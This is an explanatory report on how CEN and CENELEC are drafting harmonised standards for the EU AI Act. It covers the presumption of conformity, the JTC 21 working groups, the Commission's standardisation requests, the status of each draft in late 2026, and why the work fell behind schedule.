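# European standards for artificial intelligence: what is being written and what it does for safety and trust

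## What is a harmonised standard, and why does the AI Act depend on it?

A harmonised standard is a technical document that a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request to give companies a practical way to meet an EU law. Such standards exist for toys, lifts and medical devices. CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies whose members are national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees, are now writing a set for artificial intelligence under the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The Act places its heaviest technical duties on the makers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications or assists in robotic surgery.

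A company can comply with the AI Act without following harmonised standards. But the Act's technical duties are short and general, and once the Commission has approved a standard, authorities presume that a company following it meets the duties it covers. Much of what the Act will mean for an engineering team therefore depends on what the standards contain.

### The division of labour since 1985

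A technical standard is an agreed description of how to make, test or manage something. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that drafters use four verbs with fixed meanings: "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. A company can therefore skip every "should" and still truthfully claim to follow the standard. Drafters also class each clause as normative, which means it counts towards conformity, or informative, which means it only explains.

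In the early 1980s the European Community was still writing technical detail into its directives, often product by product, while differing national rules kept goods from crossing borders. The Council of the European Union's *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* (1985) divided the work in a way that still holds. Legislators write only the "essential requirements", the results a product must achieve to be safe, and standards bodies write the technical specifications, which stay voluntary. National authorities must presume that a product made to a harmonised standard meets the essential requirements. A producer who uses another method must prove that the product meets them. According to CEN's committee guide, *The 'New Approach'*, the same system applies throughout the European Economic Area.

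Ministers attached conditions to this arrangement. They wanted the essential requirements to be precise enough that they could be enforced and that certification bodies could apply them even where no standard existed. They also let each member state keep the power to take an unsafe product off the market, regardless of its documentation.

Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 now provides the legal framework. It covers three standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI (the telecommunications standards institute). According to the European Parliament's summary of the regulation, CEN and CENELEC work through national representation, whereas stakeholders take part in ETSI directly. Article 5 requires the standards bodies to enable small firms, consumers and other interested groups to take part. Article 10 governs the Commission's requests and its check of the results, and Article 11 allows member states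 and the Parliament to object to a standard.

### From request to presumption

The European Commission described the route in its reply to an inquiry that the European Ombudsman opened in September 2025:

1. The Commission adopts a decision, the standardisation request, that names the legal provisions for which it wants standards. For AI it did so in 2023, before legislators had adopted the Act, and it issued an amended request in 2025.
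2. Experts draft the text. For AI they work in JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, where Commission officials explain the law but do not draft.
3. When the standards bodies have finished, the Commission assesses the result against the law and the request. Its checklist includes whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could reproduce the tests.
4. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. This is the citation.
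5. From that point, whoever follows the standard enjoys the presumption of conformity.

At the time of the reply, the Commission had not yet cited any standard for the AI Act. Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to adopt its own "common specifications", which carry the same presumption, if no citation is expected and the standards bodies have refused a request, missed its deadline or delivered something inadequate. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any common specifications at that stage.

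The presumption shifts the burden of proof. An authority can ask a company to demonstrate that its system meets the Act. Without a standard, the company must build that demonstration from scratch, and the authority must judge a method nobody else uses. If the company shows that it followed a cited standard, public authorities must then disprove conformity, according to the European Commission's published answers on AI standards. Bisconti and Galisai consider this shift decisive for AI, because otherwise every provider would have to invent its own proof.

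Authorities can still rebut the presumption. An official who tests a system and finds that it falls short of the law can act on that finding. The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman describes manufacturers who rely on cited standards as "automatically deemed compliant", which is too strong if read as immunity. The 1985 resolution listed three explanations for an unsafe product: the maker did not meet the requirements, the maker misapplied the standard, or the standard itself was defective. If the standard is defective, Regulation 1025/2012 allows a formal objection, after which the Commission can keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

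Article 40 of the amended AI Act also limits the presumption, granting it only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text. A company that follows a cited standard on event logs gets no presumption that it meets the requirements on bias. Annex Z of each standard maps its clauses to articles of the law. Bisconti and Galisai warn that a vague mapping weakens the presumption and makes litigation more likely, so this annex deserves as much care as the technical clauses.

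### What the AI Act requires of a provider

The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, divides AI systems into four levels of risk. At the highest level, the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and, since the 2026 amendment, apps that generate fake nude images of real people. The other levels are high risk, limited risk, and minimal or no risk, where the Commission places most AI.

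An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that must undergo an outside assessment under certain EU product laws, or it may have a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as scoring exams, deciding on credit or recruiting staff. A system with a listed use is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but this exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

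Most of the duties fall on the provider: whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. An organisation that merely uses the system in its work is a deployer. The provider of a high-risk system must:

- run a risk management process throughout the system's life (Article 9);
- use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for and correct bias (Article 10);
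- draw up technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, for which smaller firms may use a simplified form (Article 11);
- build in automatic logs of events (Article 12);
- give deployers clear instructions and enough insight to interpret the output (Article 13);
- design the system so that people can oversee it, override it and stop it (Article 14);
- achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15);
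- operate a documented quality management system covering the whole of this work (Article 17).

Article 40(1) attaches the presumption to Section 2 of the chapter on high-risk systems, which ends with Article 15. The quality management duty is in Article 17, which belongs to Section 3. The Commission has nonetheless requested a standard on quality management and treated Article 17 as a duty for which a standard can give the presumption. The Digital Omnibus added a passage to Article 40(2) that mentions a presumption for both sections, but the passage concerns standards for companies that must comply with the AI Act and a product law together. Legislators left the sentence in Article 40(1) unchanged. A company relying on a cited quality management standard would therefore have weaker support in the text than one relying on a standard for logs, which fall under Section 2.

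### What an engineer can get from Article 15

For example, a small company might sell employers a tool that reads the CVs for a vacancy and ranks the applicants. Recruitment is a listed use and the tool profiles people, so the company would be the provider of a high-risk AI system and would have to meet every duty listed above.

Suppose its engineers want to know how accurate the ranking has to be. The official wording, on the European Commission's page *Article 15*, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure, metric or test. The company must declare the system's accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, so it has to choose some. The article also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults.

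Articles 8 and 9 add a little detail. Under Article 8, compliance depends on the intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Under Article 9, the company must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has defined beforehand, which must again be "appropriate" to the purpose.

For a ranking of job applicants, accuracy could mean agreement with experienced recruiters' past choices, but then a tool might score well by copying their prejudices. It could also mean how well the top-ranked applicants later performed in the job, but the company would have no such information about applicants whom employers turned away. Even if the company settled on a metric, the article gives no basis for deciding whether 80 per cent is enough. Two careful teams could reach opposite answers, and neither would know in advance whether an inspector would agree.

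*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity. The wording on accuracy also looks thin compared with what ministers wanted in the 1985 resolution, which was requirements that a certification body could apply straight away, without a standard. It is hard to see how such a body could do that when the Act only asks for an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The AI Act therefore relies on its standards more heavily than the original design allowed for.

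The law's vagueness is defensible, because no single figure could suit both a CV-ranking tool and a system that looks for tumours, and any figure in the law would become outdated. The same difficulties apply to the standards. JTC 21's main task is to write horizontal standards, which cover AI systems in all sectors, and Bisconti and Galisai argue that these cannot set performance thresholds that make sense everywhere. A miss rate that people tolerate in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose that horizontal standards fix the methods of testing and the form of the evidence, and that sector standards set the numbers.

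If they are right, the engineers can expect a horizontal standard to give them a procedure for choosing a metric, testing against it and reporting the result with its uncertainty, but not a numerical threshold. The procedure would still be very useful, because an inspector can check whether a company followed it far more easily than whether its system's accuracy was "appropriate". But without a further standard for recruitment tools, the company would still choose the threshold.

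### Published standards, cited standards and certificates

People who follow this field often run together a published standard, a cited standard and a certificate, and companies' marketing does not help.

Anyone may follow a published standard, but by itself it has no legal effect under the AI Act. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023 on managing AI within an organisation. The European Commission concluded that it could not serve for Article 17, because its concept of risk and the aim of its management system differ from the Act's. A company can follow ISO/IEC 42001 fully, and pay an auditor to confirm it, without gaining any presumption of conformity with the Act.

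The Commission cites a standard by putting its reference in the Official Journal after assessing it. The text may be the same as when the standard was published, but the Commission accepts, in light of rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law only once it is cited. Following it remains voluntary, but under Article 17 a provider that does not apply the relevant harmonised standards in full has to write down what it will do instead.

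A certificate applies to a particular provider and its system. A notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, issues it after examining the provider's quality management and technical documentation. According to Osborne Clarke's text, the certificate lasts at most five years for AI in regulated products and four for the listed uses. It can be renewed, and the notified body can suspend or withdraw it if the system stops meeting the requirements.

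Many high-risk systems will never have a certificate, because providers assess their own systems for most of the listed uses, including recruitment. The company with the CV-ranking tool could follow all the cited standards and have the presumption of conformity on each point they cover, but still have no certificate. A maker of facial recognition software that chose not to apply the standards would have to go to a notified body, and if it passed, it would have a certificate without having had the presumption.

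## Who writes Europe's AI standards, and what have they been asked for?

CEN and CENELEC have national members, so most people who work on a European AI standard take part through a body in their own country, such as DIN in Germany, AFNOR in France or Danish Standards. CEN-CENELEC says a company or university that wants to join has to contact that body first. National bodies run "mirror committees", in which local experts read the European drafts and work out a national position. DIN lists Germany's as a joint committee with the electrotechnical organisation DKE.

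The national bodies must also adopt each finished European Standard as a national standard without altering it, under the internal rules cited on the cover of CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022) explains that this gives the whole market one text instead of 34 conflicting national ones. This market is wider than the EU. Slides from 2024 by Danish Standards show BSI, the British body, among the three organisations that run secretariats for the AI committee and its working groups.

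ETSI, the third European standards body, has its own AI security programme, but the Commission did not ask it to write standards for the AI Act.

### JTC 21 and its five working groups

CEN and CENELEC set up a temporary focus group on AI in December 2018. It wrote a roadmap for AI standards and a response to the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI before disbanding. In March 2021 the two organisations announced a permanent successor. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC launched a new Joint TC on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) cites the White Paper response and a German roadmap as the basis for the decision. The new committee, JTC 21, began work on 1 June 2021 and now has over 300 experts from more than 20 countries.

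Danish Standards provides the secretariat of JTC 21 and, in 2024, also ran the secretariats of three working groups. The Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC oversee JTC 21 and can intervene in its work. They did so in October 2025, adopting what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls "an exceptional package of measures" to speed up the AI Act standards.

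The drafting itself happens in the working groups. CEN-CENELEC's page gives their remits, and a newsletter that the European Trade Union Confederation edits for the committee, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), lists what each had on its desk in February 2026:

- Working Group 1, the Strategic Advisory Group, looks after overall strategy and questions that cut across sectors. It is writing a guide to how the standards fit together. One of its task groups tries to bring in people whom standards work usually misses.
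- Working Group 2, on operational aspects, covers how a provider runs its organisation. It has quality management, risk management and conformity assessment.
- Working Group 3, on engineering aspects, has datasets, bias, computer vision and language processing, and follows an international project on logging.
- Working Group 4, on foundational and societal aspects, writes the "AI trustworthiness framework", a standard in several parts that runs from logging to robustness. It also handles ethics, fundamental rights and environmental impact.
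- Working Group 5 works on cybersecurity. JTC 21 added it after the other four, and ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that members had voted on its main project by September 2024.

Work on a single article of the AI Act can be split among several working groups. Three groups cover Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Working Group 4 handles the general standards on accuracy and robustness, Working Group 3 the methods for evaluating particular kinds of system, and Working Group 5 the security standard. Two groups work on logging under Article 12. Drafts written this way will probably sometimes use one word in two senses, or each assume that another document covers a difficult point, and the committee expects this. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), Working Group 1 runs a "technical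 coherence forum" that compares the wording of provisions across projects and uses worked examples to trace how each standard connects to the next.

### ETSI's work on securing AI

ETSI spreads its AI work over about a dozen technical bodies. A European Commission overview written before the first request describes the early part of this work. In October 2019 ETSI created an industry group on Securing Artificial Intelligence to work on using AI to improve security, defending against attacks that use AI, and protecting AI systems themselves. The group published a problem statement in December 2020, a report on mitigation strategies in March 2021 and one on the data supply chain in August 2021. It then turned to security testing, the role of hardware and a common vocabulary for threats. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, collaborated with the group. An ETSI committee on human factors worked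 on human oversight and on explanations suited to users with different physical and mental abilities.

ETSI offered to collaborate with JTC 21 from the beginning, but the Commission addressed both of its requests to CEN and CENELEC alone. In 2023 it said that the AI standards should take "appropriate" account of ETSI's existing expertise. In 2025 it specified that this applied mainly to the cybersecurity standard, but also to specifications for particular sectors and to procedures for testing and validation. It told CEN and CENELEC to try to agree with ETSI on how to work together.

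Following an ETSI document on AI security may therefore be good engineering, but under these requests it helps a provider towards a presumption of conformity only if JTC 21 includes the material in a standard and the Commission then cites that standard.

### What Europe takes from ISO and IEC

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) also have a larger international programme, run by ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a joint subcommittee on AI they created in 2017. The American body ANSI provides its secretariat, according to ISO. By July 2026, SC 42 had published 44 standards and had 48 more in development, while JTC 21 had published 18 and had 35 in development, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's public portal on standards.

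The Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO and the Frankfurt Agreement between CENELEC and IEC let the European bodies adopt an international text as a European Standard. In practice, JTC 21 can choose between three routes.

It can submit a finished international standard to its own members for comment and a vote. It did this with ISO/IEC 22989, on AI concepts and terminology, and ISO/IEC 23053, a framework for describing machine-learning systems. Both became European Standards in 2023.

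The European committee can also develop a text together with the international committee. One committee leads the drafting, and both consult on the draft in parallel. The international committee leads one such project, ISO/IEC 24970, on logging. The European consultation on it closed on 10 February 2026. ETUC reports that the standard may support part of Article 12 if the Commission's assessment is positive.

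Or a working group can write the standard itself. JTC 21 calls these documents "homegrown".

The usual preference, in Danish Standards' words, is "international first". JTC 21 had a practical reason to share this preference, because a European Standard normally takes three to five years and the committee wanted the AI Act standards in two. CEN-CENELEC's *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request* (2024), a presentation by the committee's managers to an ETSI conference, puts adopting or adapting ISO/IEC texts first among the ways to save time.

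The AI Act made it harder for Europe to rely on international standards. The 2022 business plan already listed subjects on which Europe would need its own texts, including fundamental rights, the planned AI law and alignment with data protection rules. The European Commission then tightened the conditions. It welcomed cooperation with ISO and IEC in its first request, *Durchführungsbeschluss der Kommission vom 22.5.2023 über einen Normungsauftrag* (2023), as long as the results were fully in line with European values and particularities. In its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), it wrote that harmonised standards should not be based on international ones unless those could be made compatible with the AI Act's purpose and approach, including its definitions and obligations.

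The Commission instructed CEN and CENELEC to define "risk" as the AI Act does, as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A standard that defines risk differently could lead a company to work carefully towards the wrong goal. JTC 21 has therefore ended up with pairs of documents. In 2024 it was adopting ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risk management, while writing its own standard on the same subject. In late 2025 it put ISO/IEC 42001 to its members for direct adoption alongside its own quality management standard, although the Commission considers ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17.

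A buyer therefore cannot tell from the letters "EN" on a standard's cover whether the standard supports the AI Act. A company that sells worldwide may also need to follow two standards, an international one for customers who ask for that certificate and a European one for regulators. This duplication adds costs that are hardest on small firms. But the alternative would have been to grant a legal presumption of conformity to standards that were not written to implement the Act.

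### The requests of 2023 and 2025

The Commission adopted the first standardisation request, C(2023)3215, on 22 May 2023, so drafters had to start from a proposal for the AI Act that could still change. The Commission asked for standards on ten subjects:

1. risk management;
2. governance and quality of datasets;
3. record-keeping through logs;
4. transparency and information for users;
5. human oversight;
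6. accuracy;
7. robustness;
8. cybersecurity;
9. quality management by providers;
10. conformity assessment.

Under Regulation 1025/2012, a standards body can refuse a request from the Commission. CEN and CENELEC accepted this one, which gave them until 30 April 2025 to deliver the standards. They also had to send the Commission a work programme within four months and a progress report every six months.

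The Commission wanted the standards to help minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Ombudsman considers that this obliges CEN and CENELEC to make "broader discretionary choices" about how high-risk systems should work, as well as technical ones. The list fits that description. A committee can settle the format of a log entry on engineering grounds, but not how much unequal treatment of job applicants counts as bias.

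By September 2024 the AI Act had become law, and CEN and CENELEC had told the Commission of significant delays. The Commission replaced the first request with a second, C(2025)3871, on 23 June 2025. Standards catalogues such as iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) list the two requests as M/593 and M/613.

The ten subjects stayed the same. In February 2024, JTC 21's managers had said that a revised request would probably add generative AI and the sustainability of AI, but the Commission added neither.

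The legal basis and the supervision did change. The second request ties each subject to an article of the final Act. CEN and CENELEC must now report progress every three months instead of every six, and include evidence that they have used their best efforts to meet the Act's objectives. The Commission also stressed that public authorities should take part at every stage of drafting, because raising objections early can prevent a formal objection after the standard is finished.

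The new deadline is unclear. The decision gives 31 August 2025, barely ten weeks after its adoption, and sets the same date for the final report, yet it allows CEN and CENELEC two months just to update their work programme. The Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides by JTC 21's secretariat for national officials, gives the deadline as August 2026. The later year is much more plausible, especially as the decision runs until 28 February 2027. The decision has at least one other error. In providing for what would happen if CEN and CENELEC rejected the request, it cites the earlier decision that would stay in force with a 2019 number instead of a 2023 one.

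An annex to the request sets out what the standards must achieve. Each must include, where applicable, test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria". The Commission asked for rules requiring providers to select, declare, measure and validate their accuracy metrics. It defined accuracy as a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for, and warned against confusing this with statistical accuracy, which is only one possible metric. CEN and CENELEC should also supply metrics for particular kinds of system where justified. JTC 21's projects on computer vision and language processing fit that part of the request.

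The Commission expects technical documentation under Article 11 to be covered by the other standards, above all the one on quality management, rather than by a standard of its own. The conformity assessment standard has to cover both self-assessment by providers and assessments that involve an outside organisation.

The annex also defines the "state of the art", which the standards must take into account, as developed technical capability that people in the field accept as good practice. It need not include research that is still experimental. That is sensible for standards that thousands of companies may follow, but the standards will lag behind research on how to test and control AI systems, and a gap of two or three years is large in this field.

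The Commission insisted that the standards form one system, share a set of terms and reflect how the Act's requirements depend on each other. Drafters may not present a clause as covering a legal requirement if it merely refers to another standard that deals with that requirement. Each standard's Annex Z must list the relevant requirements the standard leaves out. These rules protect companies from believing that buying one standard covers everything. They also mean that a provider that wants the presumption of conformity for every duty needs nearly the whole set.

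### The requested standards in December 2026

One of the standards, JTC 21's EN 18286 on quality management, came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presented it as the first standard in support of the AI Act. The Commission cited it on 14 October 2026 in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

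The other European texts are still drafts, which carry the prefix "prEN". One of them, the trustworthiness framework prEN 18229, has been reorganised, so its part numbers in older documents can mislead. In February 2026 it had two parts, the first covering logging, transparency and human oversight, and the second covering accuracy and robustness. JTC 21 then split them up. The May 2026 draft of Part 1, which iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) partly reproduces, covers only logging. Transparency became Part 2 and human oversight Part 3.

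Luxembourg's list of July 2026 shows only the three parts just named and has no general standard on accuracy or robustness. Both subjects have since returned under new numbers. DIN, the German standards body, lists accuracy as Part 4 of the *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-4) and robustness as Part 5 (prEN 18229-5). It opened both projects on 4 August 2026. Its entry for Part 2 still had the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", above a description of a standard on transparency.

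The table gives the latest recorded stage for each standard. "Enquiry" means the public enquiry, when anyone may comment on a draft and national members vote on it. The last two rows list joint projects under international leadership.

| Number | Subject | AI Act article | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Published July 2026; cited 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Draft submitted for enquiry, May 2026 |
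| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Draft submitted for enquiry, May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | Draft issued; German edition dated January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | Draft issued; German edition dated September 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | 15(3) | Project opened in Germany, August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | 15(4) | Project opened in Germany, August 2026 |
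| prEN 18281 | Evaluation of computer vision | 15(3) | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15(5) | Draft issued; German edition dated June 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43 | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | 12, in part | Enquiry closed February 2026; in development, July 2026 |
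| prEN ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluation of language processing | 15(3) | In development, July 2026 |

The only standard cited so far covers how a provider organises its work. It supports Article 17, where the legal basis for the presumption of conformity is weakest. No standard yet gives that presumption for Articles 9 to 15, which set the requirements for the high-risk system itself.

The standards furthest behind cover some of the subjects on which the Act gives engineers the least guidance. In February 2026 the working group was about to send its text on accuracy and robustness to the Commission for a check before enquiry. Six months later DIN was registering the two subjects as new projects. The drafters presumably kept much of what they had written, but formally both standards were back near the start. Work on bias and datasets has also been slow. Working Group 3 held a three-day workshop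 on the two drafts in January 2026 and aimed to send them to the Commission by 15 June, but the July list still showed both in development.

### Work outside the request

JTC 21 also writes documents that the Commission did not ask for or that only support the requested standards. EN 18274, published in 2026, sets out the knowledge, skills and attitudes that a professional AI ethicist should have. The draft standard prEN 18287 covers how to evaluate the environmental impact of AI systems and follows a 2025 technical report on sustainable AI. Technical reports inform readers and do not set requirements. Earlier ones dealt with conformity assessment and data governance, and the committee is preparing others on fundamental rights impact assessments and on risk management in critical digital infrastructure. Providers may get the most use from prCEN/CLC/TR 18347, in which Working Group 1 explains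 how the harmonised standards relate to one another and to the Act. According to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, TR 18347 contains neither requirements nor guidance and will not lead to a presumption of conformity.

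## How does a draft become a standard, and why are these late?

EN 18286, on quality management, is the only requested standard to have gone through every stage from project to citation. It failed its first vote and took almost a year to get from the public enquiry to the Official Journal. The others are further behind, and their lateness is one of the main reasons legislators postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026.

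### The stages

A standard begins as a work item, a registered project with a number, a title and a scope. The scope fixes what the document may cover, and drafters need approval to change it. JTC 21 finished its draft on risk management in December 2025, but ETUC reported that two months later it was still waiting for approval of a revised scope.

An editor in the working group writes the text, and the other experts comment on it. The editor proposes an answer to each comment, and an expert who disagrees can file a "reconsideration request", which the group settles at a meeting. In late 2025 the working group was dealing with more than 400 of these requests on risk management alone, according to ETUC. The group seeks consensus, which in standards work means that no serious objection remains, even if some people preferred a different text.

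The Commission then checks the draft. In November 2025 it confirmed that it would do this for every requested AI standard before the public enquiry, to see whether the text could later qualify for citation. It had learned from other fields, where it relied on outside consultants to assess standards. It told the Ombudsman that faults were commonly found only when the standards bodies presented a text for citation, so the text was rejected or revised again.

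After the check, CEN and CENELEC open the public enquiry. They send the draft to their national members, who collect comments in their own countries and vote. Anyone in a member country may comment, including people who don't belong to a standards body, but some national consultations close before the European deadline.

A draft passes only if a large enough share of the national members vote in favour and their countries account for a large enough share of the population. The first condition stops a few large countries from passing a text that most members reject, and the second stops many small countries from outvoting the countries where most of Europe's people live.

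The working group then revises the text in response to the comments, and the national members hold a formal vote on the finished version. If they approve it, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. The Commission then makes its final assessment and cites the standard if the result is positive.

### How EN 18286 got through

The enquiry on EN 18286 was the first for any standard in the Commission's request. CEN and CENELEC opened it at the end of October 2025 and closed it in late January 2026. The draft missed both thresholds and received 1,288 comments on about 55 pages of text.

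The project editor had proposed an answer to every comment by February, and the group set aside five days in London in early March for requests for reconsideration. The catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists 11 June as the closing date of the formal vote and shows a small change of scope. The enquiry draft was for "organizations that provide AI systems", but the later description adds that the standard is primarily for organisations that place high-risk systems on the market or put them into service.

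CEN-CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, and announced its publication on 30 July. The standard had no legal effect under the AI Act at that point because the Commission had not yet cited it. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) gave the expected date of citation as "later in 2026". The Commission cited the standard on 14 October and announced this five days later, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. A company that bought the standard in August and followed it fully therefore had no presumption of conformity until mid-October.

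The two dates are easy to mix up. For example, the European Parliament's research service wrote in a briefing updated a week after the citation that the standard "was published in October 2026".

### The deadlines

CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline in the first request and, according to the European Parliament's research service, the August 2025 deadline in the second. JTC 21's secretariat had been working towards August 2026. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC set a new target of the last quarter of 2026. That quarter is almost over, and only EN 18286 has been published.

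JTC 21 also fell behind on its shorter-term plans. The table compares the target dates ETUC reported in December 2025 with what is known to have happened since.

| Standard | Target in December 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Finish the draft by mid-December 2025 | Met; enquiry draft dated May 2026 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1) | Enquiry on 23 January 2026 | Split into three parts; logging draft for enquiry dated May 2026 |
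| Accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2) | Enquiry on 11 February 2026 | Split into two new projects, opened in Germany in August 2026 |
| Conformity assessment (prEN 18285) | Enquiry by February 2026 | Still in development in July 2026 |
| Bias (prEN 18283) and datasets (prEN 18284) | Working drafts by early 2026 | Still in development in July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Settle comments by the end of January 2026 | Draft issued; German edition dated June 2026 |

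The risk management draft was ready on time but took about five months to reach enquiry, while the Commission checked it and JTC 21 tried to get the new scope approved. Checking drafts before the enquiry may well prevent a worse delay at the end, but it adds a step to a schedule that had no slack.

### The February 2025 review

The Commission saw signs of trouble two months before the first deadline, when it reviewed all the draft harmonised standards for the AI Act together in February 2025. The reviewers were about a dozen officials from several units of its digital department and from the Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service. They used the checklist that the Commission intends to use for its final assessments.

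The European Commission grouped the main faults into three areas: the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards worked together, and each standard's structure and scope. It did not say whether the requirements were too detailed or not detailed enough. The checklist requires unambiguous wording and reproducible tests, which suggests they were not detailed enough. Drafters must also avoid interpreting the law or repeating it unsuitably. A clause requiring a provider to ensure "appropriate" accuracy would fail because it would copy the Act and leave the required level open.

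These problems were hard to fix. Late in 2025 the Commission reviewed the working draft on cybersecurity and asked for so many improvements that the team began what ETUC called "a comprehensive redrafting exercise". The two-part trustworthiness framework was due to go to the Commission in early 2026, and JTC 21 then split it into five parts. The timing suggests that the Commission's views on structure and scope influenced the split.

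Under one item on the checklist, a standard must set requirements for a product's design and properties, not for the company's competence or resources. This fits poorly with Article 17 of the AI Act, which regulates the company. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 even had clauses headed "Resources" and "Competence". The Commission still cited the standard, so it presumably applies this criterion loosely where the Act itself regulates the company.

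### Why the work took so long

At JTC 21's plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, Commission officials attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise. About 200 people from 22 European countries had registered for the meeting, but the committee still seems to have had too few people able and willing to write the difficult parts. According to the working groups' reports from the same month, the dataset team was asking for more contributions, and the team writing the conformity assessment standard had just been relaunched. The group on risk management had put aside a planned catalogue of risks to finish the main text sooner.

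The subject is also new. A committee on lifts can write down tests that laboratories have run for decades, but much of what the AI Act covers, such as bias in a system that ranks people, had no settled test. The Commission asks for objectively verifiable criteria based on accepted good practice. Where the field has not yet accepted any practice, drafters can only leave the clause vague, which fails the Commission's assessment, or invent a method and persuade everyone else to agree to it, which takes a long time.

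The law was also unsettled while the standards were being drafted. The AI Act entered into force only on 1 August 2024, nine months before the first deadline. By then the drafters knew that the request would change, because the European Commission had announced the revision in its 2024 work programme for standards. The revised request arrived in June 2025, and the Commission proposed amending the Act five months later. JTC 21 did not expect that proposal to affect its work much.

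However, the amendments changed provisions that drafters were working on. Article 10(5) set out when a provider may process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. Legislators deleted that paragraph and put a wider version of the rule in a new Article 4a. Any draft on bias that referred to the old paragraph now needs correcting, including the annex that maps its clauses to the law. Legislators also removed machinery from the group of products to which the Act's technical requirements apply directly.

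The deadline probably mattered just as much, since it allowed less than two years for work that normally takes three to five. EN 18286 was cited three years and five months after the first request. That is an ordinary pace for a European Standard, and a fairly good one given that the law it concerns did not exist when the work began.

### The October 2025 shortcuts

The Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC met from 14 to 16 October 2025 and agreed on two main changes. They asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee, to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also decided that a draft that passed its enquiry could be published without a formal vote.

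A small group can write faster than a large one, but it changes the other experts' role. Under the decision, the working groups receive each of the six drafts "for information and final comments". People who had negotiated a text for years would then comment on one that others had finished, late in the process and under time pressure. A small group also makes it harder for outsiders to follow who decided what. Complaints about openness have continued since then, and on 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman called for more transparency in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

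Dropping the formal vote also gives a national body a reason to vote against a draft at the enquiry if it wants changes in the first edition. Normally it can vote for the draft, send in its criticisms, and expect the working group to deal with them before the final vote. Under the shortcut, JTC 21 would deal with comments on an approved draft only in the next version of the standard, which it would start preparing straight after publication. That incentive may have contributed to the result on EN 18286, whose enquiry opened two weeks after the decision. If the draft had passed, the 1,288 comments would have had to wait for a second edition, while companies began to build their procedures around the first.

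CEN-CENELEC defended the measures as exceptional and temporary. It said it had consulted its institutional partners and the EU-recognised organisations that represent small firms, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. It also pointed out that every draft would still go to the working groups and then to a public enquiry open to all national members and stakeholders. The Commission supported the decision.

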